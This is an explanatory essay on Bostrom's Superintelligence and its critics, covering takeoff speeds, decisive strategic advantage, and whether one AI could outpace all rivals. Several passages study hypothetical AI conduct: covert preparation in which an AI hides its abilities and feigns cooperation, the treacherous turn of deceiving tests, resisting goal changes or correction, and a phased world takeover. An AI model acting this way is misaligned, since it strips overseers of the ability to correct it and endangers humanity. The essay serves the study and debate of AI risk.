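| Missile with several independently targeted warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The table counts the Soviet fusion test of 1955 rather than an earlier one in 1953, because most of the 1953 device's energy did not come from fusion. In many of these races, the follower had help from espionage or published information.

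Six races between the same two countries are a small sample, and all of them required large physical projects. Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may be a closer comparison for AI. Academics discovered two central ideas of public-key cryptography in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had secretly known both since the early 1970s (p. 82), a lead of several years.

Bostrom thinks globalisation and surveillance may shorten leads but are unlikely to eliminate them, because some projects will have better staff or happen on better ideas. With a vast number of serious competitors, the two best would probably finish close together, but he observes that a technology race usually has only a handful (p. 275).

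Lags of a few months to a few years between projects are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Bostrom therefore considers it highly unlikely that two projects would go through a fast takeoff at the same time, and highly likely that several would go through a slow one together. A moderate takeoff could go either way (p. 82). The historical lags support his case only in combination with chapter 4's argument for very rapid growth, because the United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not come to dominate the world.

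### When a six-month lead is enough

Two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and still finish far apart. Bostrom compares them to cyclists climbing a steep hill, where the gap between them grows once the leader passes the top and speeds down the other side. In his numerical example (p. 82), a takeoff lasts one year, with nine months from human level to crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. One project starts six months before its nearest rival. When the leader finishes, the follower is six months into its own takeoff and three months short of crossover.

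Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage and could disable its competitors. His example depends on the lead being longer than the three months between crossover and strong superintelligence. He does not derive those three months from Box 4, where a thousandfold gain takes 18 months after crossover. In that model, a follower six months behind would pass crossover a year before the leader completed that gain, although the follower would still end up far behind.

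Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, questioned the nine months before crossover. She pointed out that most of a system's improvement in this period comes, by definition, from the rest of the world. This suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. If so, the leader would reach crossover among similarly advanced competitors, and its advantage would have to come almost entirely from the last three months.

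Participants in the discussion also disagreed about how quickly a rival could copy the leader. Bostrom argues that a rival using a worse method might need many months to switch to a better one, even if it could monitor the leader closely. One participant asked why a government with good surveillance could not run the leader's code. Others replied that monitoring a project might not give a rival access to its code, and that the rival might have different computers or take time to accept that its own method had failed. In the two-project calculation, a rival that could copy the leader within days would overcome most of its disadvantage. Bostrom's conclusion therefore requires the leader to protect its methods until the takeoff ends.

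### Whether resistance would stay low

In the discussion of chapter 4, one participant doubted that overhangs would still exist when a machine reached human level. The participant asked why an AI that could read very quickly would not have read most of the internet by then, and why its developers would not already have bought more hardware if it was cheap and useful. *Superintelligence 6* records another objection, that two of Bostrom's three arguments about algorithms explain only how people might mistake low resistance for high. The remaining argument, about a single missing insight, could apply to any technology.

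The doubts about reading have proved sound. Developers now train language models on huge amounts of web text from the start, so the models do not gain their knowledge in a sudden burst at human level. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists removing duplicated text from this training data among the easy gains that AI research has already used up. Developers can still add hardware, but only as fast as they can obtain it.

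The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues more broadly against sustained explosive growth. He considers the prediction of such growth an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. Ideas usually get harder to find as research goes on. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. Any step that is hard to speed up can hold back the whole process, and energy, capital and the laws of physics also limit growth. He also warns against assuming that steep growth will continue. A well-known model from 1960 projected that world population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth slowed instead.

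Thorstad finds Bostrom's scenarios about emulations, reading and hardware plausible, but sees no reason why they would produce an intelligence explosion. He thinks the missing-insight and hidden-reasoning scenarios merely restate the hope that progress will be sudden. His most specific objection is that the falling-resistance model requires the 18-month doubling in Box 4 to come from roughly constant effort. The semiconductor industry kept Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014 only by increasing its research effort about eighteenfold.

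Bostrom concedes in an endnote that these inputs rose and that Moore's law alone therefore overstates progress per unit of effort (p. 274). He suggests that an 18-month doubling is more plausible once software advances are included. Thorstad does not discuss this endnote.

Growth can be explosive even if research becomes less productive in the economists' sense, so the eighteenfold rise in research effort doesn't rule out the explosive growth in Box 4. Transistor counts that doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014 grew about 3 million-fold, and the number added each year grew by the same factor. Since effort rose only eighteenfold, the effort per added transistor fell enormously. If transistor counts stand for intelligence, recalcitrance fell roughly as 1/I^0.8 instead of 1/I. With that change and the same starting growth rate, the post-crossover equation gives a thousandfold gain in about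 23 months instead of 18.

But this defence works only if intelligence keeps pace with hardware, and Thorstad argues that it does not. He cites Thompson and colleagues' research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, where exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. If intelligence rises linearly while effort rises eighteenfold, recalcitrance rises, and the model in Box 4 no longer produces even exponential growth.

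Whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, and a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Neither measure shows how much better a machine has become at AI research, the ability that matters for Bostrom's feedback loop.

A commenter on *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom on LessWrong, argued that recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, would have to rise at least in proportion to intelligence to prevent an explosion. If it rose in exactly that proportion, a system supplying all its own effort would gain the same amount of intelligence every month. But a slower rise would also undermine the case for a runaway leader, because a fixed lead in months becomes an ever larger multiple only if growth is faster than exponential. If recalcitrance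 grew as the square root of intelligence, intelligence would grow as the square of time, and the leader's proportional advantage would shrink.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* responds to recent criticism of this kind by academic philosophers. It concedes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but defends the possibility that self-improvement could change AI capabilities enough in a short time to matter for safety. This more modest claim does not show that one project could gain a lead like the one in the two-project calculation.

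### Current estimates of the feedback

Economists avoid some of the problems of measuring intelligence by asking how research output responds to research effort. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the standard ratio, r = λ/β, where λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra effort and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and A measures how efficiently it uses them. Doubling A doubles the research labour, and A increases at a rate proportional to A^(1 + λ − β). If r is above 1, growth accelerates even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

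Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, argues that this ratio is incomplete because it treats enough weak researchers as a substitute for any strong one, as if some number of first-year students could do better AI research than a leading scientist. Tadepalli's model therefore requires AI both to become able to do a larger share of research tasks and to do more work per unit of computing on the tasks it can already do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only humans can do limit overall progress, while a fixed stock of computers has to cover more work if only the range of tasks grows.

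Each kind of progress has its own return, and both returns must exceed 1 for growth to keep accelerating without more computers or human researchers. From recent data, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the range of tasks (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) but only 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that vary the inputs across their plausible ranges, sustained acceleration occurs 49 per cent of the time. The speed of efficiency progress matters most. Acceleration never occurs in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, but occurs in 85 per cent of the fifth where it improves fastest.

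AI researchers have been more doubtful. In a survey that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites, their median estimate was a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth two years after machines reach a high level of general ability.

Tadepalli's result makes Bostrom's feedback loop a serious possibility, but it does not show that the loop would run as fast as it does in Box 4. The model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power needed to train new systems and run experiments. A shortage for training or experiments could slow progress even if both returns exceed 1. When the smaller return is below 1, growth slows over time, and a six-month lead gives the leading project a shrinking proportional advantage.

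## Bostrom's case from a large lead to takeover and a single chance

A project with a large lead over everyone else could still choose not to use it. In chapters 5 to 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains why an AI with such a lead might take over the world, and why nobody could then undo the takeover.

### The argument in steps

Bostrom spreads the argument over several chapters and never numbers its steps. One way to set it out is:

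1. An AI reaches strong superintelligence, which gives it a large gap over humanity.
2. No other project has an AI of similar ability at that time, so there is also a large gap over rivals.
3. An AI with both gaps has a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The AI acts as a single agent and will use this advantage if doing so serves its goals.
5. Unless its makers have succeeded in giving it suitable goals, its goals will conflict with human interests.
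6. Once it has used its advantage, nobody can switch it off, replace it or change its goals.
7. Humanity therefore has one chance to give the first such AI the right goals.

The premise about conflicting goals explains why humanity could easily waste its chance. The other premises explain why there would be only one chance and, if true, also mean that good goals would be as permanent as bad ones. Bostrom presents the steps as plausible or likely, not certain. If each of the six premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be about 26 per cent, which is still an enormous risk when the possible outcome is extinction.

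Other summaries of the book treat the two gaps differently. *Don't Fear the Reaper* combines them in the proposition that a system with enough intelligence relative to other intelligent systems will have a decisive strategic advantage. An argument map called *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* derives catastrophe from the two theses about goals and the claim that a superintelligence could take control of everything on Earth. It has no premise about rivals, so it makes the gap over humanity look sufficient. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 article on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds a premise that the AI would capture most of the accessible universe. The claim that humanity gets a single chance doesn't depend on that premise, since an AI that never left Earth could still prevent anyone from correcting it.

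The lead in chapter 5 belongs to a project run by people. Bostrom argues in chapter 6 that the power lies more immediately in the AI, which might be able to defeat its makers as well as the rest of the world (p. 95).

### Six superpowers

Bostrom lists six tasks that would matter to an AI seeking control, and calls sufficient skill at any of them a superpower (pp. 93–95). He uses this list, rather than a single number, to describe a superintelligence's power. If an AI had an IQ of 6,455, he remarks, people would still have no idea what it could do (p. 93).

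| Superpower | Skill | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Designing better AI | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Forecasting and long-term planning | Defeating intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Recruiting helpers and influencing governments |
| Hacking | Exploiting flaws in computer systems | Seizing computers, money and infrastructure |
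| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Creating military and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Doing valuable intellectual work | Buying hardware, services and influence |

To have a superpower in intelligence amplification, technology research or economic productivity, an agent must substantially exceed the rest of global civilisation combined (p. 104). An AI that earned several billion dollars a year would fall short in economic productivity by a factor of about ten thousand (p. 277). For strategising, social manipulation and hacking, Bostrom compares the agent with whoever it has to outwit, such as rivals or security experts.

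Only one agent at a time can therefore have a given superpower. If two AIs were equally good at technology research, neither would have that superpower, however far both surpassed human scientists. In an endnote, Bostrom allows a looser sense that compares an AI only with human civilisation, so both could have the superpower (p. 279).

He also writes that a full-blown superintelligence would have all six superpowers (p. 93). In the strict sense, this is true only of an AI that has no close rival and does more than meet his definition of superintelligence.

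A single superpower might not be enough for a takeover. In *Superintelligence 8*, the online reading group's 2014 discussion of chapter 6, one participant worried about an AI that could only trade shares but might gather trillions of dollars for its owners. Another replied that the world would close its stock markets rather than tolerate such dominance. People can defend against a narrow skill by changing or abandoning the activity it applies to. An AI that could also plan, persuade and hack would be much harder to contain this way.

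### The takeover scenario

Bostrom describes a possible takeover in four phases (pp. 95–97), assuming that the AI wants to seize power and has "as yet no peers".

In the pre-criticality phase, human researchers do most of the work of improving the AI. The recursive self-improvement phase begins when the AI becomes better at designing AI than they are. It then improves itself rapidly, acquires all six superpowers and becomes strongly superintelligent.

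During covert preparation, the AI makes a long-term plan and hides its abilities from its makers. It may pretend to be cooperative while it gets access to more computers, money and human helpers. The overt implementation phase starts when it no longer needs secrecy. It might then attack people and any automated systems that could oppose it. If it were sure that nobody could interfere, it might simply pursue its own construction projects until the Earth was uninhabitable.

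Bostrom warns against concentrating on the details, because a superintelligence could probably find a better plan than any human can describe. He argues that its power "resides in its brain, not its hands" (p. 99), and that one human accomplice could be enough for it to start acting in the physical world. He concedes in an endnote that its advantage in technology research might be smaller where progress depends on physical experiments (p. 277).

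The assumption that the AI has no peers is especially important during covert preparation. Hiding from human programmers is easier than hiding from another AI of similar ability, which could look for the same security flaws, notice unusual purchases and warn people. A rival could also be making its own preparations.

### What each form would contribute

Bostrom's account of the strengths of speed, collective and quality superintelligence suggests how the takeover scenario would differ between them, though he does not work through it separately for each.

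Speed would help most during covert preparation. An AI running at 10,000 times human speed would have more than a year to think for every hour that passed for its operators. It could search computer code for flaws or test a plan against many possible responses before anyone reacted. It would still have to wait for human helpers and factories.

A collective could do many jobs at once, such as running businesses and negotiating with thousands of people. It would also be hard to destroy. In a later chapter, Bostrom points out that killing nine-tenths of a population of digital minds would hardly deter them if they could restore the dead from backups (pp. 177–178).

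But he allows that a collective superintelligence made of enough human-like minds might have the economic productivity superpower without the strategising one (p. 93). Such a collective might lose to much poorer opponents. Strategy is hard to divide among workers because its parts depend on each other. He imagines an organisation that can run most kinds of business and invent most technologies, yet neglects the largest risks and collapses after a short period of explosive growth (p. 55).

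Quality superintelligence could supply the missing skill. An AI with strategic concepts beyond human understanding might find a way to win that its opponents could not recognise even as it happened. The first superintelligence's success could therefore depend heavily on its form.

### Whether equal reach assumes an absence of rivals

This difficulty seems to disappear in a world without competing agents, which is where Bostrom applies his claim that the three forms have equal indirect reach. In such a world, any system above a minimum level can eventually acquire the abilities it lacks, so its starting level matters little. A collective with poor strategic skill, for example, could build a better strategist. Where agents have conflicting goals, he says, their abilities relative to each other also matter (p. 99).

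Bostrom defines a "wise singleton" as a united power that has no external opponents, is patient and is careful about existential risks. He concludes that the abilities of present-day humanity would be ample for such a power to eventually colonise much of the accessible universe (p. 103). Even people with stone axes and fire 20,000 years ago might have had enough ability (p. 104). A strong superintelligence and a band of Stone Age hunters could therefore both be above the minimum level without being equals in a fight.

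When a system has rivals, equal reach helps it only if it can acquire its missing skills before it loses its lead. Suppose a collective superintelligence has the world's most productive economy but plans no better than a competent government. If it needs two years to build a superior strategist, and a rival needs only six months to exploit its mistakes, it will lose its lead before the strategist is ready, and its equal reach won't help.

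The claim that the three forms could achieve the same things in unlimited time therefore doesn't assume that any of them has a lead over its rivals. But using this claim to argue that any form could take over does assume a lead, one large enough to protect the leader while it remedies its weaknesses.

A defender of Bostrom can answer that this might take very little time. An AI skilled at intelligence amplification could use that skill to develop all the others, including empathy and political judgement (p. 92). Even an AI that was good only at strategy might get human researchers to work on improving it (p. 95). If the leader could go from poor to superhuman strategic skill in a week, a one-month lead would be plenty.

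This answer shortens the lead that the argument requires but does not eliminate it. If rivals can amplify intelligence equally well, they can fix their own weaknesses during the same week. The leader must therefore be better at amplifying intelligence or have started doing it earlier. A collective that excels at running businesses might not have this skill at all. The answer therefore works best for an AI that is already well past crossover while its rivals are not, as with the project that has a six-month lead.

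### Why people hold back and an AI might not

Having the power to take over does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Bostrom considers what the United States could have done with its nuclear monopoly after 1945 (pp. 87–88). The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both supported launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the US government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected it because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies.

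Bostrom gives five reasons why a human group might not use a decisive strategic advantage, and argues that these might not apply to an AI (pp. 88–90).

People usually get less benefit from each additional unit of a resource. Few would bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state would not risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of having ten times as much. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would be indifferent between taking and refusing either bet, and would take either if the odds were slightly better.

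Suppose an AI can keep 1 per cent of the world's resources by cooperating, but would get everything if a takeover succeeded and nothing if it failed. If its satisfaction is proportional to its resources, it gains on average from any attempt with more than a 1 per cent chance of success. If its satisfaction rises only with the square root of its resources, the chance must be more than 10 per cent. In either case, the AI would attempt a takeover that was almost sure to succeed. Diminishing returns therefore deter an AI much more when the outcome is uncertain than when it has a decisive advantage.

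Bostrom argues that an AI that wanted only a limited amount could still be dangerous. If its goal were to make at least a million paperclips, it could never be completely sure that it had counted correctly, so it would have some reason to continue (pp. 123–124). This argument assumes that the AI tries to make success as probable as it can, because an AI satisfied with being 99 per cent sure could stop.

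Another of the five inhibitions is that many people settle for a good enough result. They also refuse to do certain things whatever the benefits, or act as they think their role requires. Bostrom says that an artificial agent need not make decisions in these ways, which leaves open whether its designers could make it do so.

Uncertainty also discourages people from seizing power, since revolutions often turn out differently from what their leaders promised. A superintelligence might predict the consequences better, though its predictions would be less reliable if other superintelligences were making plans it could not see.

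Conspirators also have to fear each other. In Bostrom's example, sixty members of a group of a hundred take power and exclude the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could exclude the other fifteen. Anyone might end up excluded, so all hundred have reason to defend the existing rules. An AI that is a single unified agent doesn't have this problem, although a group of people controlling it might (p. 277).

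A participant in *Superintelligence 8* questioned this unity, suggesting that several personalities with different goals might run on the same hardware and restrain each other. Another participant thought the arrangement would be fragile, because each personality would have an incentive to take computing time from the rest.

Acting as a single agent is a particular problem for collective superintelligence. A loose collective of a million human-like minds would have a million sets of interests, and becoming more capable would not by itself unite them. Bostrom describes a possible solution in chapter 11, a "superorganism" whose members are all fully committed to a common goal (p. 179). He observes that creating one would require a partial solution to the problem of controlling AI, because somebody would have to give many agents the same goal. That goal could still be a bad one, which would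 make the superorganism hostile.

The last inhibition is the damage a takeover would do. Conquering the world with nuclear weapons would have been catastrophic even for the winner. But a power with much better technology might disarm everyone else without hurting anybody, or persuade whole populations to accept its rule.

Bostrom concludes only that a superintelligence with a large enough advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it to take over. Some of his reasons depend on the size of the AI's lead more than others. A larger lead makes a takeover easier and its outcome more certain, which also makes diminishing returns less important. Whether the AI obeys fixed rules or acts as one agent depends on how people build it, not on the size of its lead.

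### Goals that conflict with human interests

The premise about conflicting goals rests on the two theses from chapter 7. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) illustrates the orthogonality thesis with an agent as intelligent as Einstein that wants only to count blades of grass. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, even that agent would probably have reason to gain resources.

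The instrumental convergence thesis depends more on the gaps than it first appears to. Bostrom predicts that a superintelligent singleton, which has no serious opponents, would acquire resources without limit. He adds that an agent competing with others of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile, and that nobody yet fully understands how the possible presence of other superintelligences would change an agent's reasons (p. 114). Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a formal model to reach a related conclusion. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks it may not predict much, because one cannot always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. He finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

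Thorstad (2026) is more critical. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he examines informal arguments and mathematical theorems for instrumental convergence and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to support the fear of AI takeover. For example, an agent could find extra resources useful but not worth a conflict with humanity. A decisive strategic advantage would answer part of this objection, because the AI would lose little in such a conflict, but it would not show that the AI had any goal that required one.

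*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom changes what he means by intelligence. To explain how an AI would gain all six superpowers, he needs intelligence to include nearly every human cognitive ability. But when he defends the orthogonality thesis, he means only skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends (p. 107). According to the article, an AI able to reflect on ethics and the meaning of life would be very unlikely to remain devoted to paperclips.

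A reader replied that some famous intellectuals combined a deep knowledge of literature and moral philosophy with terrible aims. An AI could likewise understand an argument against its goal without being moved by it, as Bostrom also suggests (p. 280). The objection is stronger against the claim that one kind of skill would quickly lead to all the others, because a talent for planning need not include a talent for persuasion or laboratory work.

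### Why there would be only one chance

The claim in Bostrom's preface that "we will only get one chance" (p. vii) depends on an unfriendly superintelligence having both the motive and the ability to resist correction.

Having any goal gives an AI a motive to resist having that goal changed. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, can predict that there will be fewer of them if people make it want something else (pp. 109–110). Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a 2014 review of the book, argues that because the AI will resist changes once it is running, its developers have a single chance to give it the right goals, before it starts. But people could overpower and retrain a weak AI that resisted, so the first choice of goals is final only if the AI is strong enough to defeat every such attempt.

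A large lead could also strengthen the motive. Bostrom notes that an agent might change its own goals to win the trust of potential partners, for example by adopting a final goal of keeping its promises (p. 110). An AI that needs no partners has less reason to make such a change.

The single chance applies to the first AI able to stop people from correcting it, however many failures come before it. Earlier projects might run out of money or never produce a superintelligence, and others could learn from those failures. A failure that destroys humanity's future can happen at most once, and only a project that had succeeded at nearly everything else could cause it (p. 120).

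Bostrom thinks that even successful tests of earlier systems may provide little reassurance, because of what he calls the treacherous turn (pp. 116–119). An AI with bad goals has as much reason as one with good goals to behave well while people can still stop it. Suppose that before a test, an AI's makers think good and bad goals equally likely, and that an AI with good goals would pass 99 per cent of the time. If an AI with bad goals would pass only half the time, a pass raises the probability of good goals to 66 per cent. If it would also pass 99 per cent of the time, the probability stays at 50 per cent. An AI could also turn on people without having deceived them. For example, one told to make its sponsor happy might do so by being helpful until it became able to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Bostrom does think that an AI is vulnerable at one moment, when it has first realized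 that it should hide its intentions but has not yet hidden that realization (p. 282).

### What remains without each gap

If several AIs reach strong superintelligence together, none has a large lead over the others, and the argument no longer supports the conclusion that one AI would permanently impose its goals. The comparison with gorillas still applies, because people would be much less capable than any of the AIs. Human survival would depend on the AIs' goals and how they dealt with each other. People could not correct the AIs on their own, but they might have a second chance if some of the AIs helped them correct the rest.

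*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that even if only one AI had become superintelligent, AIs just below that level might still be able to resist it.

Bostrom thinks that a world with several superintelligences might not last. A later breakthrough could give one of them a decisive advantage even if its lead were only a few days (p. 177). If research ran a thousand times faster than it does among humans, a three-day lead would equal about eight years of work at human speed. He notes that this advantage would disappear if ideas also spread between rivals a thousand times faster. The AIs might also form a singleton by agreeing to a treaty and creating an agency strong enough to enforce it (pp. 180–184). Humans might have no say in either case.

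Suppose one project is years ahead of the others, but its AI is still less capable than human civilisation as a whole. The project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage in principle, because Bostrom's definition includes advantages other than intelligence. A government might combine the AI with a powerful army, for example. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions how much intelligence such an advantage would require and whether persuasion alone could achieve it. In this case, people rather than the AI would probably decide whether to seize power, and all five human inhibitions would apply to them.

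Bostrom's argument gives much less reason to expect the AI itself to take over. As long as its abilities stayed limited, its makers would have more than one chance, because they could switch it off after a failure and try again. The orthogonality thesis would be unaffected, and an AI clever enough to understand its tests would still have reason to hide bad goals. Those problems would also remain if neither gap existed. Brundage therefore finds the book useful for designing less powerful AI systems even if no dominant superintelligence ever appears.

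## The case that capability spreads too evenly for one winner

Bostrom's argument depends on one AI being far ahead of both humanity and every other AI. Robin Hanson, Paul Christiano and Eric Drexler accept that machines may eventually surpass people at nearly everything, but they doubt that one project would reach that point alone. They think new abilities would spread as they appeared, through sales, copying and competition, so even the leading project would face a world that had improved along with it.

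### Intelligence as many skills

Hanson had debated Yudkowsky six years before Bostrom's book came out, and he objected to the book on similar grounds. He uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many kinds of task. In his view, a mind does these tasks by combining modules that each do a limited job. A system with wide abilities probably needs thousands of good modules, so there is no single place to improve intelligence. If a project doubles the quality of ten modules out of a thousand equally important ones, its average ability rises by 1 per cent.

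While one project improves its modules, everyone else is improving theirs. Software companies usually sell their innovations, which pays for more work and lets others build on the results. Bostrom's fixed civilisation baseline leaves out this shared progress. Hanson asked what would let one small project innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Better software makes it easier to write better software, but it helps people outside the project nearly as much as those inside. A project can keep its improvements secret, but it gives up the revenue that would have helped it grow.

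Robin Hanson compared Bostrom's readers with someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in a city square until everyone bowed down. Industry actually needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson also gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team used its tools to improve those same tools, but it never came close to displacing anyone. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big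 ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak to be a fair test. He also mentioned that an AI could gain power in a way Engelbart couldn't, by taking over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defending them against other AIs. A good design doesn't give its inventor that kind of exclusive control, because many people can use it at once.

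Hanson restated his objection in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes the passage in full. Hanson argues that a small team could take over the world within days or months only if it found a powerful new architecture, or overall design, for its AI, kept the design secret, and used it to become better than everyone else combined at innovation or theft. He gives fifteen reasons for doubting this. For instance, in sixty years of AI research, architecture had made only a modest difference to performance, and better algorithms seemed to follow from better hardware. He adds that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites support his claims less firmly than his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

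One of the fifteen reasons concerns apes. Hanson thinks humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, so a small difference between brains could have had enormous effects once sharing passed some threshold. Yudkowsky instead infers that a small change to an ape's brain must have improved its performance in many areas at once, because evolution adds only a few genes at a time. Humans, whose brains evolved for chipping flint and outwitting one another, can also build nuclear power plants. If AI developers found a similar change, it would improve most of the thousand modules together, and the calculation above would no longer apply.

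Large language models are evidence against Hanson's picture of separate modules, because one training process makes a model better at translation, programming and mathematics together. He also guessed in 2014 that software might need centuries to rival human abilities, which was far too long. But much of the progress in these models has come from bigger computers, as he would have expected.

A broad improvement can also spread beyond whoever finds it. One reply to Hanson cites Malcolm McLean, who reorganised world trade by having ships and lorries carry standard boxes instead of individual goods. This shows how much a single idea can do, even without new ships or ports, but other firms adopted containers too, and McLean did not gain control of world trade.

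### A team 10,000 times as productive

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument in a 2014 guest contribution to Katja Grace's reading group. A small group with a better technology will usually still do research more slowly than the rest of the world, because it is so much smaller. It also has a reason to sell or lease the technology, which is worth more when more people use it. Grace's example is the invention of writing. A lone inventor would probably have gained little by hoarding it, though they might have thought it the perfect tool for a private rise to power. Countries at war have a stronger reason for secrecy, but Christiano expected alliances to share technology until at most a handful of factions remained.

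Anyone who predicts a single winner therefore has to explain what makes AI unusual. Bostrom's main answer is that an AI project's productivity might rise abruptly, and Christiano asked how large the rise would have to be. In his example, a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times more productive would produce output worth about $10 trillion a year, compared with world output of roughly $80 trillion in 2014.

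| Rise in productivity | Team's yearly output | Compared with the world of 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 1 trillion dollars | Less than the world spent on its armed forces |
| 10,000 times | 10 trillion dollars | About an eighth of world output |
| 80,000 times | 80 trillion dollars | Equal to world output |

Christiano made the first two comparisons in general terms, and the last row extends his example. He thought a 10,000-fold jump conceivable but unlikely.

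The calculation favors the team by assuming that it could sell 10,000 times as much without lowering its prices or running short of materials. It also depends heavily on the team starting small. A company that already spent 100 billion dollars a year would reach the same output with a hundredfold rise. The example is therefore a better argument against a secret laboratory winning than against a giant company winning, though governments and competitors could watch the giant company more easily.

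Diego Caleiro, another member of the group, replied that a project need not out-produce the world to dominate it. Control of a well-chosen part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. A project could also steal, and if it stole faster than the world economy grew, it would eventually hold most of the world's wealth. An economy of 80 trillion dollars growing at 3 per cent a year adds 2.4 trillion, so the project would have to steal more than that each year, which is still far less than the world produces. Caleiro pointed out that the Italian mafia combines theft with legitimate business, controls part of the police and keeps the rest from working together.

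Christiano answered that theft helps a project only if it is better at theft than the rest of the world. He thought AI looked more suited to production than to war, which needs large investments in people and equipment. A firm that dominated the economy would be more likely to have its assets seized than to rob everyone else without serious consequences. He granted that a sophisticated AI might do well in an all-out conflict with the world of 2014, because nobody was prepared. But he would have been surprised if people were still unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

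Yudkowsky had much less faith in preparation. In 2021 he pointed to the Covid pandemic, complaining that regulators kept working slowly and that rich countries stopped hurrying to build vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. If governments respond to AI in the same way, they may not protect their property and armed forces from it in time.

The group also discussed the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred soldiers defeated empires that far out-produced them. Several participants objected that epidemics and large numbers of local allies helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could have allies too, for example by advising one side in a human war. The conquests are good evidence that output is a poor measure of power when one side has weapons and knowledge that the other lacks. But the Aztecs could not buy or study steel swords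 before the Spaniards arrived. If AI companies sell their products as they develop them, the leader's opponents will already be using something close to its AI.

Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. He thought a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might suddenly hold 90 per cent if the world came to value those resources far more highly. This could happen if AI research quickly grew from a small part of the economy to the most important part and few people had foreseen it. Without a very fast change in capability, he wrote, "I don't see much reason to think of AI as exceptional."

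### Whether weaker AI would transform the world first

Christiano argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that a change that fast would probably not come without warning. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, he reasoned, someone will build a slightly worse one that transforms the world almost as much. The first superintelligence would then arrive in a world where powerful AI was already widely used.

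From this he predicted that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the current doubling time at about 25 years. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year.

At that pace a short lead would give little advantage. If AI ability doubled only as fast as output, a six-month lead would make the leader 9 per cent more capable, rising to 41 per cent once output doubled every year. AI ability could well grow faster than the economy, which would make the lead larger, but rivals would still have had years of obvious AI progress in which to invest.

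Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepted that every breakthrough has precursors but denied that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology has anything like 95 per cent of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started a self-sustaining reaction, it was a pile of material almost able to sustain one. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, but in his view only its successor, AlphaFold 2, did so well enough to start replacing other methods.

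His most worrying example is deception, where a small improvement in ability may greatly change an AI's behaviour. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of its intentions from its operators has reason to do nothing suspicious, because they might notice the rest, but it is free to act once it can hide all its intentions.

Yudkowsky also doubted that weaker AI would show up in economic statistics. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval and distribution take up most of the time. He therefore expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly destroyed the world.

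Christiano answers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees by arguing that evolution did not select apes for usefulness, so usefulness could jump as a side effect of something else. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He replied that a different process may produce a different curve, but that Christiano had not shown the new curve would be smooth.

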